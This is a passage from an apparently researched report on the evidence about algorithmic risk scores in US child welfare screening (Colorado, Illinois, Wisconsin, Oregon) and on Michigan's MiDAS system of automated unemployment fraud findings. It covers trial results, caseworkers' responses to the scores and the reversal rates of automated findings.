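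Still, the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the score helped. The changes in wording are small. Grimon and Mills trained a model to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had the score, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded teams to think about family history. If so, a simpler reminder might achieve some of the same benefit for less than the tool's cost of about $280,000 over its first two years.

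### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. These are better material than notes, which contain only what someone thought worth writing down. The recordings date from soon after the county introduced its score and come from a larger trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, in which the county gave the score to some teams and withheld it from others.

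The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. On average, they spent three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on a first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score, which teams were supposed to open only after forming their own view.

If the score matched that view, the team noted the agreement and moved on. Mid-range scores frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores "useless". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later left home for foster care or another placement. That percentage might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams talked only about the score.

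When a score contradicted their judgment, the teams usually looked for a fault in the tool. Some said it gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because child protection had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Other teams guessed that a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, had pushed the score up. Others pointed to facts the tool did not have, for example, that the earlier allegations were about a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

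Many of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did not use the new report. But some rested on the mistaken assumption that a parent's criminal record raised the score, when Douglas County's model did not use criminal records. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials. The teams also questioned scores selectively. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision, although a tool that overweights the past does so in those cases too.

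They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. A score of 16 led one caseworker to press colleagues about the child's lacerations, which nobody could rule out as a sign of abuse. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation of both.

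Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical association between scores and decisions across the transcripts (*p* = 0.72). They do not say how many of the 207 reports had a score available, so we cannot calculate a rate from the two changed decisions. The caseworkers also knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

The larger Douglas County trial also found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter. They also point out a weakness in the design: the trial assigned the score to teams by the day, so a family reported twice could move from one group to the other. Because of this and disruption from COVID-19, the trial could not detect effects on children's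 later outcomes.

### Attention or justification

The transcripts fit poorly with the attention explanation. In Douglas County, a surprising score did prompt caseworkers to discuss old concerns, recent changes and custody, the same subjects that Grimon and Mills counted as signs of better attention in the notes they studied. But the Douglas teams mostly raised these subjects to defend a decision they had already made. Word counts can't show whether a team mentioned custody because it was reconsidering the arrangement or because it was dismissing a score of 19.

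The two counties used the score at different moments. In Grimon and Mills' trial, teams checked the score after hearing the report and before discussing it, so the score could influence the discussion. In Douglas County, teams opened it at the end. Forming a view first can help people avoid being misled by a wrong score, as the Allegheny screeners showed when faulty software gave them wrong scores, but the score can then do little to direct their attention. Nobody has compared the two sequences in a trial.

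A few changed decisions could also be enough to reduce harm. The roughly 20 children who avoided the worst harm in Grimon and Mills' trial were less than 1% of those whose teams could see a score. Two changed decisions in at most 207 reports is a rate of at least about 1%. A researcher could therefore see teams give little weight to nearly every score in a county where the tool was still protecting some children.

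Both changed decisions in Douglas County were responses to a high score, whereas high scores did not lead to extra investigations in the other county. Attention to complementary information could plausibly explain the lack of extra investigations, but the Douglas transcripts offer little direct support for that explanation.

### A score that only morning teams could see

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a risk score over a longer period, in the large western county where screening teams have about fifteen minutes per report. The county introduced its tool in December 2021. Because of a limitation in the county's case management system, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, one per child per report.

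The study is weaker than that figure suggests. Its main regressions use 6,845 records and compare reports on which the team used the score with reports on which it did not. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their discussion that they could not do this, because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch.

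After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. The mix of callers and families also differed somewhat. Without reliable data from before the launch, nobody can say whether morning teams had always screened in a larger share.

With all statistical controls included, the share of low-risk and medium-risk reports screened in was about nine percentage points lower for teams that used the score. For very-high-risk reports, the difference was about two points. Teams that used the score also sent fewer low-risk families to a formal investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool mainly spared low-risk families.

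An appendix to the same paper has different results. It compares about 22,800 records by whether the score was available, which avoids the problem that teams may choose to consult it on certain kinds of report. Relative to very low-risk reports, the score did not reduce screening for low-risk reports, but raised it by 8.5 points for high-risk ones. The results on repeat reports also conflict. One calculation links use of the tool to fewer repeat reports within two years, while in another, 56% of children were reported again when teams used it, compared with 51% when they did not.

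Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Staff may have learned from the score and applied those lessons to every report, or they may have kept looking at it out of habit but stopped caring about it. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. It is not possible to distinguish between these explanations with the data available. This study provides the weakest causal evidence of the four, but it is a useful warning against judging a tool by its first few months.

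### Supervisors in Northampton County

In the most recent trial, people did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. In the trial, the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual case records.

Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that access widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

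Supervisors directed more help and more removals to the children whom the tool ranked highest, which is enough to explain this result without a shift of attention. The fall in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous. Some children may have been safer, but others had left the home that callers would have reported, which could reduce reports whether or not the removal was good for the child.

| Study | Who saw the score | Response to high scores | What happened to children |
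|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Screening teams | No extra investigations | Less harm in hospital records; no clear change in repeat reports or removals |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Screening teams | Two changed decisions | Not studied |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening teams, mornings only | Depends on the comparison | Conflicting results on repeat reports |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | More placements and services | Fewer repeat reports |

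The contrast may be related to when staff see the score. A screening team has a phone report and a few minutes, and the most it can do is send an investigator. The Northampton trial concerned investigations, where staff can learn more about a family and arrange services. But scores do not always help at that later stage. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from more than a million maltreatment investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise its results as no clear reduction in later maltreatment, narrower racial gaps and possibly more intervention in poor families.

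### Few Black children in the Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills report that among children with below-median scores in the control group, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others. The gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score.

However, only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. Grimon and Mills divide them by risk level and by access to the score, which leaves 23 children in the smallest group. Siblings share a screening decision, and the average report lists just over two children, so those 23 may represent only about ten decisions. The county's records also lack a race for 29% of the children. Across all risk levels, the estimated fall in investigations of Black children was 13 points, with a wide margin of error.

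The trial also suggests that the score at least halved differences in later harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poor and better-off families, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported the combined result as highly significant, which the 2026 version attributes to an error in how the statistical software handled the calculation.

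### Caseworkers with the tool against the tool alone

If a score predicts harm well and caseworkers rarely follow it, an agency might do better to let the tool decide. Colorado law did not allow a trial of this, so Grimon and Mills simulated it with data from the control group. They ranked children by score and assumed the tool would send the top 30% to investigation, the same share the teams chose.

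For children on whom the team and the tool would have agreed, the actual hospital records show the outcome. For the others, Grimon and Mills had to make assumptions. If the team had investigated a child whom the tool would have passed over, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the tool.

If following the tool would have led to an investigation of a child whom the team had screened out, the researchers subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation, *R*, from the child's recorded harm, *y*. The child's simulated harm is max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *H* is the lowest possible value of the index. The researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*.

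Even with the generous assumption, teams with the score did better than the tool alone as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, a large effect that is about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. But the teams' advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The simulation shows more clearly that the tool alone would have chosen more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

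Haim and Vaithianathan reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a policy based on the score would have outperformed the staff in their county. But they measure performance by whether children were removed from home within two years. As in Allegheny County, this favours the model because screening teams judge the current allegation rather than predict what will happen over two years. Hospital records are the fairer test, although they miss neglect that never brings a child to a doctor.

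Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider screening in every high-scoring report unless the team gives reasons not to, much as Allegheny County does. Grimon and Mills looked at the children such a rule would affect, those with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out. When teams could not see the score, these children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only 0.1 more when teams could see it (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with access to the score seem to have already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught. The rule might help in an agency that ignores its scores, but in this county it would mostly have added investigations.

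### The developers' part in the research

Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny tool, also led the development of the score that Grimon and Mills tested. She worked with colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, then part of Auckland University of Technology. The centre also helped develop Douglas County's tool. It supplied Grimon and Mills with the scores and the random assignments, and a coding error by the centre complicated the randomisation. Their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, her co-author on the Allegheny evaluation by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

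These ties do not invalidate the trial. Grimon and Mills registered it in advance, and the hospital records came from a separate organisation. None of the researchers who studied the Douglas County transcripts had helped to develop the tool, and their findings are more sceptical. But Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study that found small, fading effects in the western county, so the less favourable findings do not come only from outsiders. That study does not identify who built its tool.

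### Conditions that may have helped

Grimon and Mills suggest several reasons why caseworkers worked well with the tool in the county they studied. No trial has randomly varied any of these factors, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Colorado requires screening teams, so the trial could not compare them with individuals. Grimon and Mills compared larger teams with smaller ones instead. They could not detect a difference in the overall reduction in harm, but on some measures disadvantaged groups gained more when the team was larger. Team size was not random, so something else about the days with larger teams might explain this. Haim and Vaithianathan expect group meetings to guard against automation bias, which seems plausible, but the Douglas County transcripts show that a group can also help its members find reasons to dismiss an unwelcome score.

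Another possible explanation is that caseworkers had information the tool lacked. The developers left the new allegation out of the model, partly for technical reasons, and Grimon and Mills think this reminded staff that their own judgment mattered. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which suggests that people and AI work best together when the people have more expertise and know where it lies. But no trial has compared a score that includes the allegation with one that leaves it out. The question is becoming more pressing because newer AI tools can read a caller's account, so a caseworker could no longer dismiss their output on the ground that it omits the current report. Eiermann and colleagues list such tools among the cases that still need study.

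Haim and Vaithianathan partly tested the simple display in the western county, where the score appeared with a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. They compared reports just below and just above each colour boundary, where the underlying risk was almost the same. Crossing from orange to red raised both screen-ins and formal investigations, so the colour seems to have worked as a recommendation even though the agency had not intended one. But crossing from very low to low risk had the opposite effect, and the other two boundaries made no difference, so chance may have played a part.

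Simplicity also has a drawback. Teams in both Colorado counties talked about the score and ignored the percentages beside it. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal in one county and 35% in the other, so removal was less likely than not in both.

Freedom to disagree with the score is the hardest condition to judge. Grimon and Mills' results suggest that teams used this freedom well, but no trial has compared a voluntary score with a default. Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies, because a score that staff may ignore can lose its influence, while a rule strong enough to prevent that takes away some of their discretion. Even without a rule, staff are not entirely free to disagree. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers who wanted to screen out a report worried that a supervisor would overrule them "because of the score".

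## Illinois, Wisconsin and Oregon: tools that caseworkers could not use or agencies dropped

Caseworkers elsewhere have had less discretion than the screening teams in Colorado, who could disregard a score. In Illinois, a vendor's software alerted caseworkers that thousands of children were in grave danger but gave no reasons, and the state provided no extra staff to respond. At a midwestern agency, probably in Wisconsin, caseworkers had to complete an assessment that set foster parents' pay, and they changed their answers when the pay came out too low. Oregon withdrew its screening tool in 2022, citing racial disparities.

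### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, developed Rapid Safety Feedback while running child welfare services in Hillsborough County. It used the software there to identify children who could return to their parents only under closer supervision, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. Mindshare Technology, a for-profit partner, supplied the analytics. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used the tool from 2015 to 2017, according to the ACLU of Illinois. The software searched the department's files and scored each child named in a hotline report from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury within two years.

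Allegheny County hides its score from the investigators who visit families, whereas in Illinois the alerts went to frontline caseworkers. This fitted the Illinois department's wider plans. Its slides in *DCFS Data Overview* (Harvey, 2017) present Mindshare as a first step towards showing data to more staff.

The Illinois tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 of them, all under nine years old, a probability of 100%. The Chicago Tribune obtained these figures under public records law, and Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, reproduces parts of the Tribune's report. If the scores were accurate, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would be expected to die or suffer serious injury in that time. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses*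 puts the state's rate of deaths from maltreatment in 2016 at 2.16 per 100,000 children. Even a child at a hundred times that risk would have had about a 0.4% chance of dying from maltreatment within two years.

Eckerd Connects did not defend the percentages, although serious injuries are more common than deaths. It said in a statement that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment. It called the wording on the department's screens confusing and said it had corrected the wording.

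A child can resemble most past victims of severe harm and still be unlikely to suffer it. In an invented example, 100 of 150,000 children will suffer severe harm, and 80 of those 100 are under three, have earlier reports and live with a parent's new partner. Another 2,998 children, 2% of the rest, live in the same circumstances. A child who fits this description therefore has an 80 in 3,078 chance of severe harm, or 2.6%. A caseworker who saw "95% probability" on the screen had no way to correct it for how rare severe harm is.

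The software also gave no high-risk score to two children under two who died after repeated investigations, Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle. The department had investigated Semaj's family at least ten times. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’* cites the Tribune's finding that both children's files had data entry errors and lacked information about siblings and pending investigations of adults in the home. Regulations also required the department to erase reports that investigators had judged unfounded, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). A family with several unfounded reports could therefore have the same electronic record as a family with none.

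The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Two missed deaths are weak evidence that the programme predicted poorly, since any threshold will miss some children. A better test would be to count how many of the 4,100 high-scoring children later came to serious harm, and compare that share with the share among children with lower scores. Neither Walker's remarks nor Eckerd's statement included such a count.

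Caseworkers could not judge the scores for themselves because the formula was proprietary, so they did not know which facts counted or how much. For example, a caseworker who knew that a baby's older brother had an open case couldn't tell whether the score already took it into account. The companies refused to reveal details even after the deaths, and this refusal contributed to the state's decision to drop the tool, according to *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, a New York Times Magazine article reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

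Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida and hired it without competitive bidding. *OEIG Slams DCFS and Former Director George Sheldon* (Kraft and Allen, 2017) summarises a state inspector's finding that the department's processing of no-bid contracts as grants was mismanagement. The Chronicle of Social Change lists the no-bid award among the likely reasons for ending the programme, so the cancellation was not purely a judgment on the software.

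### Thousands of alerts and no extra visits

The department's inspector general, Denise Kane, described the heavy caseloads and contract limits facing the people who received the alerts. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) said that some caseloads were 50% to 100% above the prescribed limit and that some overloaded offices offered investigators incentives to close cases. Private agencies that worked with families under contract could not refuse a case, even one scored at a 99% probability of death or serious injury. After the first month, the contract allowed for one in-person visit per month, and a high score brought no money for more visits.

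Kane argued that the department should have responded to such ratings, accurate or not, by asking whether a child needed extra services or a court's protection.

The published accounts do not give the number of alerts per caseworker, but a rough calculation shows how much time a response would have taken. One extra two-hour visit to each of the 4,100 children would take 8,200 hours, about a year's work for four people. An extra visit every week for six months would take roughly 213,000 hours, or two years' work for 53 full-time caseworkers. The department could perhaps have absorbed the single visits, but it would have needed extra funding for the weekly ones. Without that funding, a caseworker who already had twice the permitted number of families could respond to an alert only by taking time from another family.

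Eckerd replied that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. The software therefore did not flag everyone, but even a few alerts are too many for a caseworker with no time for another visit. Eckerd also said that the department had supplied faulty data, which the department acknowledged, and that better data would have produced different results.

Eckerd's most useful objection was about who received the alerts. It recommended that experienced staff trained on the model read the scores and then review the cases with frontline staff. Such reviewers could have dismissed weak alerts before they reached a caseworker. Route Fifty agreed that the alerts should have gone to supervisors, and blamed both the department and the vendor for the failure. But the intended division of work may not have been clear to everyone. A year earlier, Route Fifty's *Saving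 children, one algorithm at a time* (2016), about Oklahoma's pilot of the same software, said frontline staff would review the flagged cases.

Walker told the New York Times Magazine that she still considered prediction a good tool for making better-informed decisions, and she praised Allegheny County's openness (Hurley, 2018). Her department set out to link related investigations and considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. That would give a future model more data, but it would also leave unproven accusations on families' records.

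More recently, the Illinois Auditor General recommended that the department complete a simpler safeguard, the home safety checklists that state law requires when children return to their parents. The division that works on permanent homes for children was short 35 of the 123 supervisors it needed. The same shortage would hinder a plan to have supervisors filter alerts.

### The CANS assessment and foster parents' pay

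Unlike the Illinois caseworkers, who had too little time to act on a score they could not change, some caseworkers could influence a score because they supplied the answers that produced it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes this at an agency that worked under contract to the state and served about 900 families and 1,300 children in a large midwestern metropolitan area. The paper does not name the state, but it is probably Wisconsin, because the lead researcher, Devansh Saxena, then worked at Marquette University in Milwaukee.

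From August 2019 to March 2020, Saxena observed 55 meetings attended by about 120 employees and outside consultants, and interviewed 20 staff members. The state required the agency to use three tools: the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a checklist for the risk of sex trafficking, and a rating of each child's placement and prospects of a permanent home. The agency had developed a fourth tool, 7ei, itself. All four rely on ratings that staff enter by hand, unlike the risk scores in Allegheny County and Colorado.

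In CANS, a caseworker rates a child's needs and behaviour over the past 30 days. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child agree on the child's needs and plan services. Caseworkers complete it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. The ratings produce a recommended level of foster care, because some foster parents have training for children with greater needs. The state also used them to calculate payments to foster parents, who received more for children with greater mental health needs.

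Paying foster parents more for children with greater needs makes sense, because a child who needs several therapy appointments a week takes up more of their time. But if foster parents help a child to settle, the next assessment shows fewer needs and the payment falls. One supervisor with 30 years' experience had seen foster parents give notice because they could no longer support the child. Caseworkers wanted to avoid this, because another move can do a child lasting harm.

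Staff could not override the rate, so when foster parents objected to it, caseworkers raised the child's CANS scores until the calculation produced a higher one. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and 10 said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience how to adjust it. Some supervisors described pressure to score children higher.

Heavy caseloads made honest scoring even harder. Caseworkers were supposed to interview teachers and others who knew the child, but often had time to speak only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the result. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' yearly performance reviews depended partly on whether they submitted their assessments on time.

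Saxena and colleagues relied on interviews and observation, and did not compare recorded scores with independent assessments of the same children. Their study is good evidence that staff knew and taught the practice of changing scores, but it cannot show how many scores they changed or by how much.

### Altered answers as hidden overrides

A hypothetical seven-year-old scores high for aggression and poor sleep in March, so the foster parents receive an extra $400 a month. By September the child sleeps through the night and has not hit anyone for weeks. An accurate assessment would end the extra payment, and the foster father says they could not afford to keep the child without it. The caseworker enters the March scores again and the child stays, but the file now shows no improvement after six months of therapy.

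That file can now mislead anyone who relies on it. A new therapist might abandon a treatment that was working, and a researcher would count the case as a failure. A model trained on thousands of such files would partly predict what caseworkers had to write to secure a payment.

The caseworker in this example believed that the child had improved but recorded that the child had not. Another caseworker might enter the same score for a child who was still in distress, and a later reader couldn't tell from the records what either caseworker thought. Once staff choose a score for its consequences, it is no longer reliable evidence of what they think about the child.

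Altering a CANS assessment is effectively an override, but it is much harder to detect than the overrides in Allegheny County, where hotline workers openly rejected many wrong scores and left a record of doing so. With CANS, the payment always matches the score, so an auditor who checked whether staff followed the tool would find no overrides, even if staff had altered every assessment.

Caseworkers altered the scores for a humane reason, but the harm goes beyond a misleading file. Foster parents who complain are likely to be paid more than those who don't, even if their children's needs are the same. The state also loses the evidence that its rates are too low, because the altered scores make the higher payments look justified. A separate request for extra money, with a written reason, would let a caseworker record the child's progress and still protect the placement.

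With the agency's 7ei tool, a team discusses and rates a child and the child's carers in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions, then plans what to do next. The agency's leaders refused to combine the ratings into one number because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single measure. Staff also had less reason to alter the ratings because they did not determine anyone's pay. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 valued the open discussion that 7ei encouraged, though 11 said the tool added to a heavy workload.

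### Recommendations without the services to match

Besides inflated scores, CANS had the problem that its recommendations could be hard to follow. It might recommend a foster home with specialist training, but the area had too few of them, so the decision often depended on which home had space. A caseworker could agree with the recommendation and still place the child elsewhere. An agency that counted such cases as overrides would mistake a shortage of homes for disagreement with the recommendation.

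The placement rating had a similar defect. Teams could do little to improve it because judges and district attorneys made the legal decisions about a child's permanent home. One consultant explained that a court date could change a rating to "Good" even if the legal process then took three years. In 35 of the 40 meetings about permanent homes, teams left the rating until near the end and completed it because they had to.

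The trafficking checklist caused problems closer to those in Illinois. Staff had to refer a child to a specialist team if they ticked three "at-risk" signs, such as unexplained money or clothes, or a single more serious one. Thirteen interviewees said it had alerted them to signs they had not considered, but 15 said it missed important context. One case manager worried about a teenage girl who had a long-term boyfriend and, in her view, did not need a referral. A referral would have given the girl a new case manager and ended her relationship with the current one, which had taken time to build. A supervisor on the specialist team described an influx of unnecessary calls.

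These failures need different remedies. A higher alert threshold, or a trained reviewer who could dismiss weak alerts, could have reduced the load on Illinois caseworkers and the trafficking team, but neither would have created any specialist foster homes. More foster homes would make the CANS recommendations usable, although caseworkers would still have a reason to raise the scores as long as those scores determined pay.

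*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on a two-year ethnography to describe how tools can harm an agency's decision-making, apart from any harm to a particular family. Administrative records leave a great deal uncertain, which makes predictions from them unreliable. When a tool works badly, decisions become inconsistent, and caseworkers have to do what the paper calls "repair work" to get the process going again, with no extra time for it. Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool based on the effects of trauma that led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. A business case for a tool can easily count the hours it will save and leave out the repair work and this investment.

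### Oregon's return to a questionnaire

Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool, which was inspired by Allegheny County, gave hotline screeners an estimate to combine with their own judgment and the information they had gathered. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case*, a small group of screeners began using it in December 2018, some at the state hotline and others in a district covering three counties. The department hoped the tool would direct resources to the families at greatest risk.

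On 19 May 2022 the department's deputy director, Lacey Andersen, emailed staff that they would stop using the tool by the end of June. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022) reports that the decision followed "extensive analysis" and aimed to reduce disparities. The Associated Press had reported a few weeks earlier that Allegheny County's tool flagged Black children disproportionately. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) quotes Andersen's commitment to "continuous quality improvement and equity".

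A department spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a more practical reason. The state was adopting a method called Structured Decision Making, and the old tool did not work with the new screening process, according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022). Both reasons may be true. But the disparities reported in the news were found in Pennsylvania, and these accounts include no figures for Oregon's tool, so we can infer little from its withdrawal about how well it worked or how screeners used it.

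With Structured Decision Making, which many other child welfare agencies use, staff answer a fixed set of questions that lead to a recommended response. A screener can see every question and explain the result to a supervisor, which was impossible with Rapid Safety Feedback. But a federal issue brief from March 2025, quoted in CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, described the manual tools that most agencies use as slow, prone to human error and poor at prediction. CAI is a vendor with an interest in predictive analytics.

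Oregon did not start a general move away from predictive tools. In a 2021 survey that Saxena and Guha cite, the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that favours these tools, describes a growing national movement towards them. A federal review by ASPE, a research office in the US health department, reports that agencies buying from a vendor still worry about losing control of the model and disagree about whether caseworkers should see detailed scores.

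A questionnaire also gives staff control over the inputs again. Oregon's screening answers do not set anyone's pay, so screeners have less reason to alter them than the caseworkers who used CANS. But a screener who knows which answer triggers an investigation could still choose it or avoid it based on whether they think the family needs one. The agency could check for this by having a second person listen to a sample of recorded calls and answer the same questions without seeing the first answers.

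## Michigan: automated findings of unemployment fraud

The child protection tools described so far left people to decide whether to investigate a family. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began to let software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that a claimant had committed fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it. In a later review, the agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken some part.

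### From a wage record to a debt

The agency hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build most of the system, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, to advise on it and manage the project. The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Five claimants sued both companies and several officials, and *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (December 2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how the system worked.

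MiDAS compared claimants' statements with records from employers and government bodies. A discrepancy might be wages in a week when the claimant had reported none, or an employer's statement that a worker had quit rather than been laid off.

MiDAS created some wage discrepancies by averaging income. Employers reported wages by the quarter but claimants reported them by the week, so MiDAS divided each quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, calls this "income-spreading". If a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, MiDAS would assign her $500 for each of the thirteen weeks. She would appear to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from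 early April to late June 2014. Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged income.

The software then sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why they had felt entitled to them. A "yes" to the first question led to a finding of fraud. So did a "no" if the claimant then ticked any of three listed reasons, one of which was apparently needing the money. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes at length from an April 2016 audit in which Michigan's Auditor General examined the questionnaire.

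Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they did not reply, the default decision was that they had committed fraud on purpose. The form didn't set out the facts behind the suspicion or warn claimants about the default decision, although CSG had advised the agency to make clear that a reply was not voluntary.

Failing to answer a questionnaire is weak evidence of intent to defraud, particularly when the agency sends it long after the benefits have stopped. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud for not answering. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in her account unread because she was no longer claiming. That was careless,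 but it is not evidence that she lied in 2013.

The penalty was two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether it reached $500. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take part of the person's wages. Appealing on time did not always prevent collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910 and still lost his tax refund in June 2015. The agency later accepted that he had been eligible for every payment and had hidden nothing.

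Penalties also brought in money for the agency, whose penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to state budget analysts cited in the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M*.

### What the agency wanted from its staff

People wrote the rule that silence meant fraud. The agency adopted it before it began working with FAST, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). MiDAS let the agency apply the rule to far more people. The Auditor General counted 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation in the eighteen months to March 2015, or about 3,350 a month. If an examiner had spent two hours on each, reading the file, calling the claimant and asking the employer for weekly wages, the work would have occupied about 45 people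 full time, and automation let the agency issue the findings without paying for those hours.

However, the CSG advice that the court quotes was about staff attitudes, not staff numbers. CSG said staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination because it is viewed as too punitive", and urged the agency to reverse that culture. It also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as one saying the overpayment resulted from a mistake. Some of that reluctance may have let real fraud go unpunished, but it was also a form of human oversight, because an examiner who thinks a fourfold penalty is harsh has a reason to ask whether the claimant made an error.

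CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision for an examiner to review, and that an examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval. Agreeing would have needed no approval, so it would have been easier to accept a suggested finding of fraud than to reject it. The agency went further than CSG recommended and let MiDAS issue findings itself, usually at night. Staff could also issue findings, but they used the same decision rules as the software.

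### Reversal rates with and without staff

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they describe different sets of cases.

| Date of figures | Cases reviewed | Kind of case | Fraud finding not upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7,328 | Cases the agency took back from appeal judges | 92% |
| December 2016 | 22,427 | Decided by computer alone | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | Some staff involvement, review half finished | 47.5% |
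| August 2017 | 40,195 | Decided by computer alone, never appealed | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 | Started by computer, referred to an investigator, never appealed | 44% |

The earliest figure comes from FOX 17 (2015), a local television station. The 93% figure is the best known, partly because headlines such as the one on Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) applied it to the state's fraud findings in general. According to Bridge Michigan, it is based on the 22,427 cases the agency had reviewed out of 53,633. The agency confirmed fraud in 1,462 of them.

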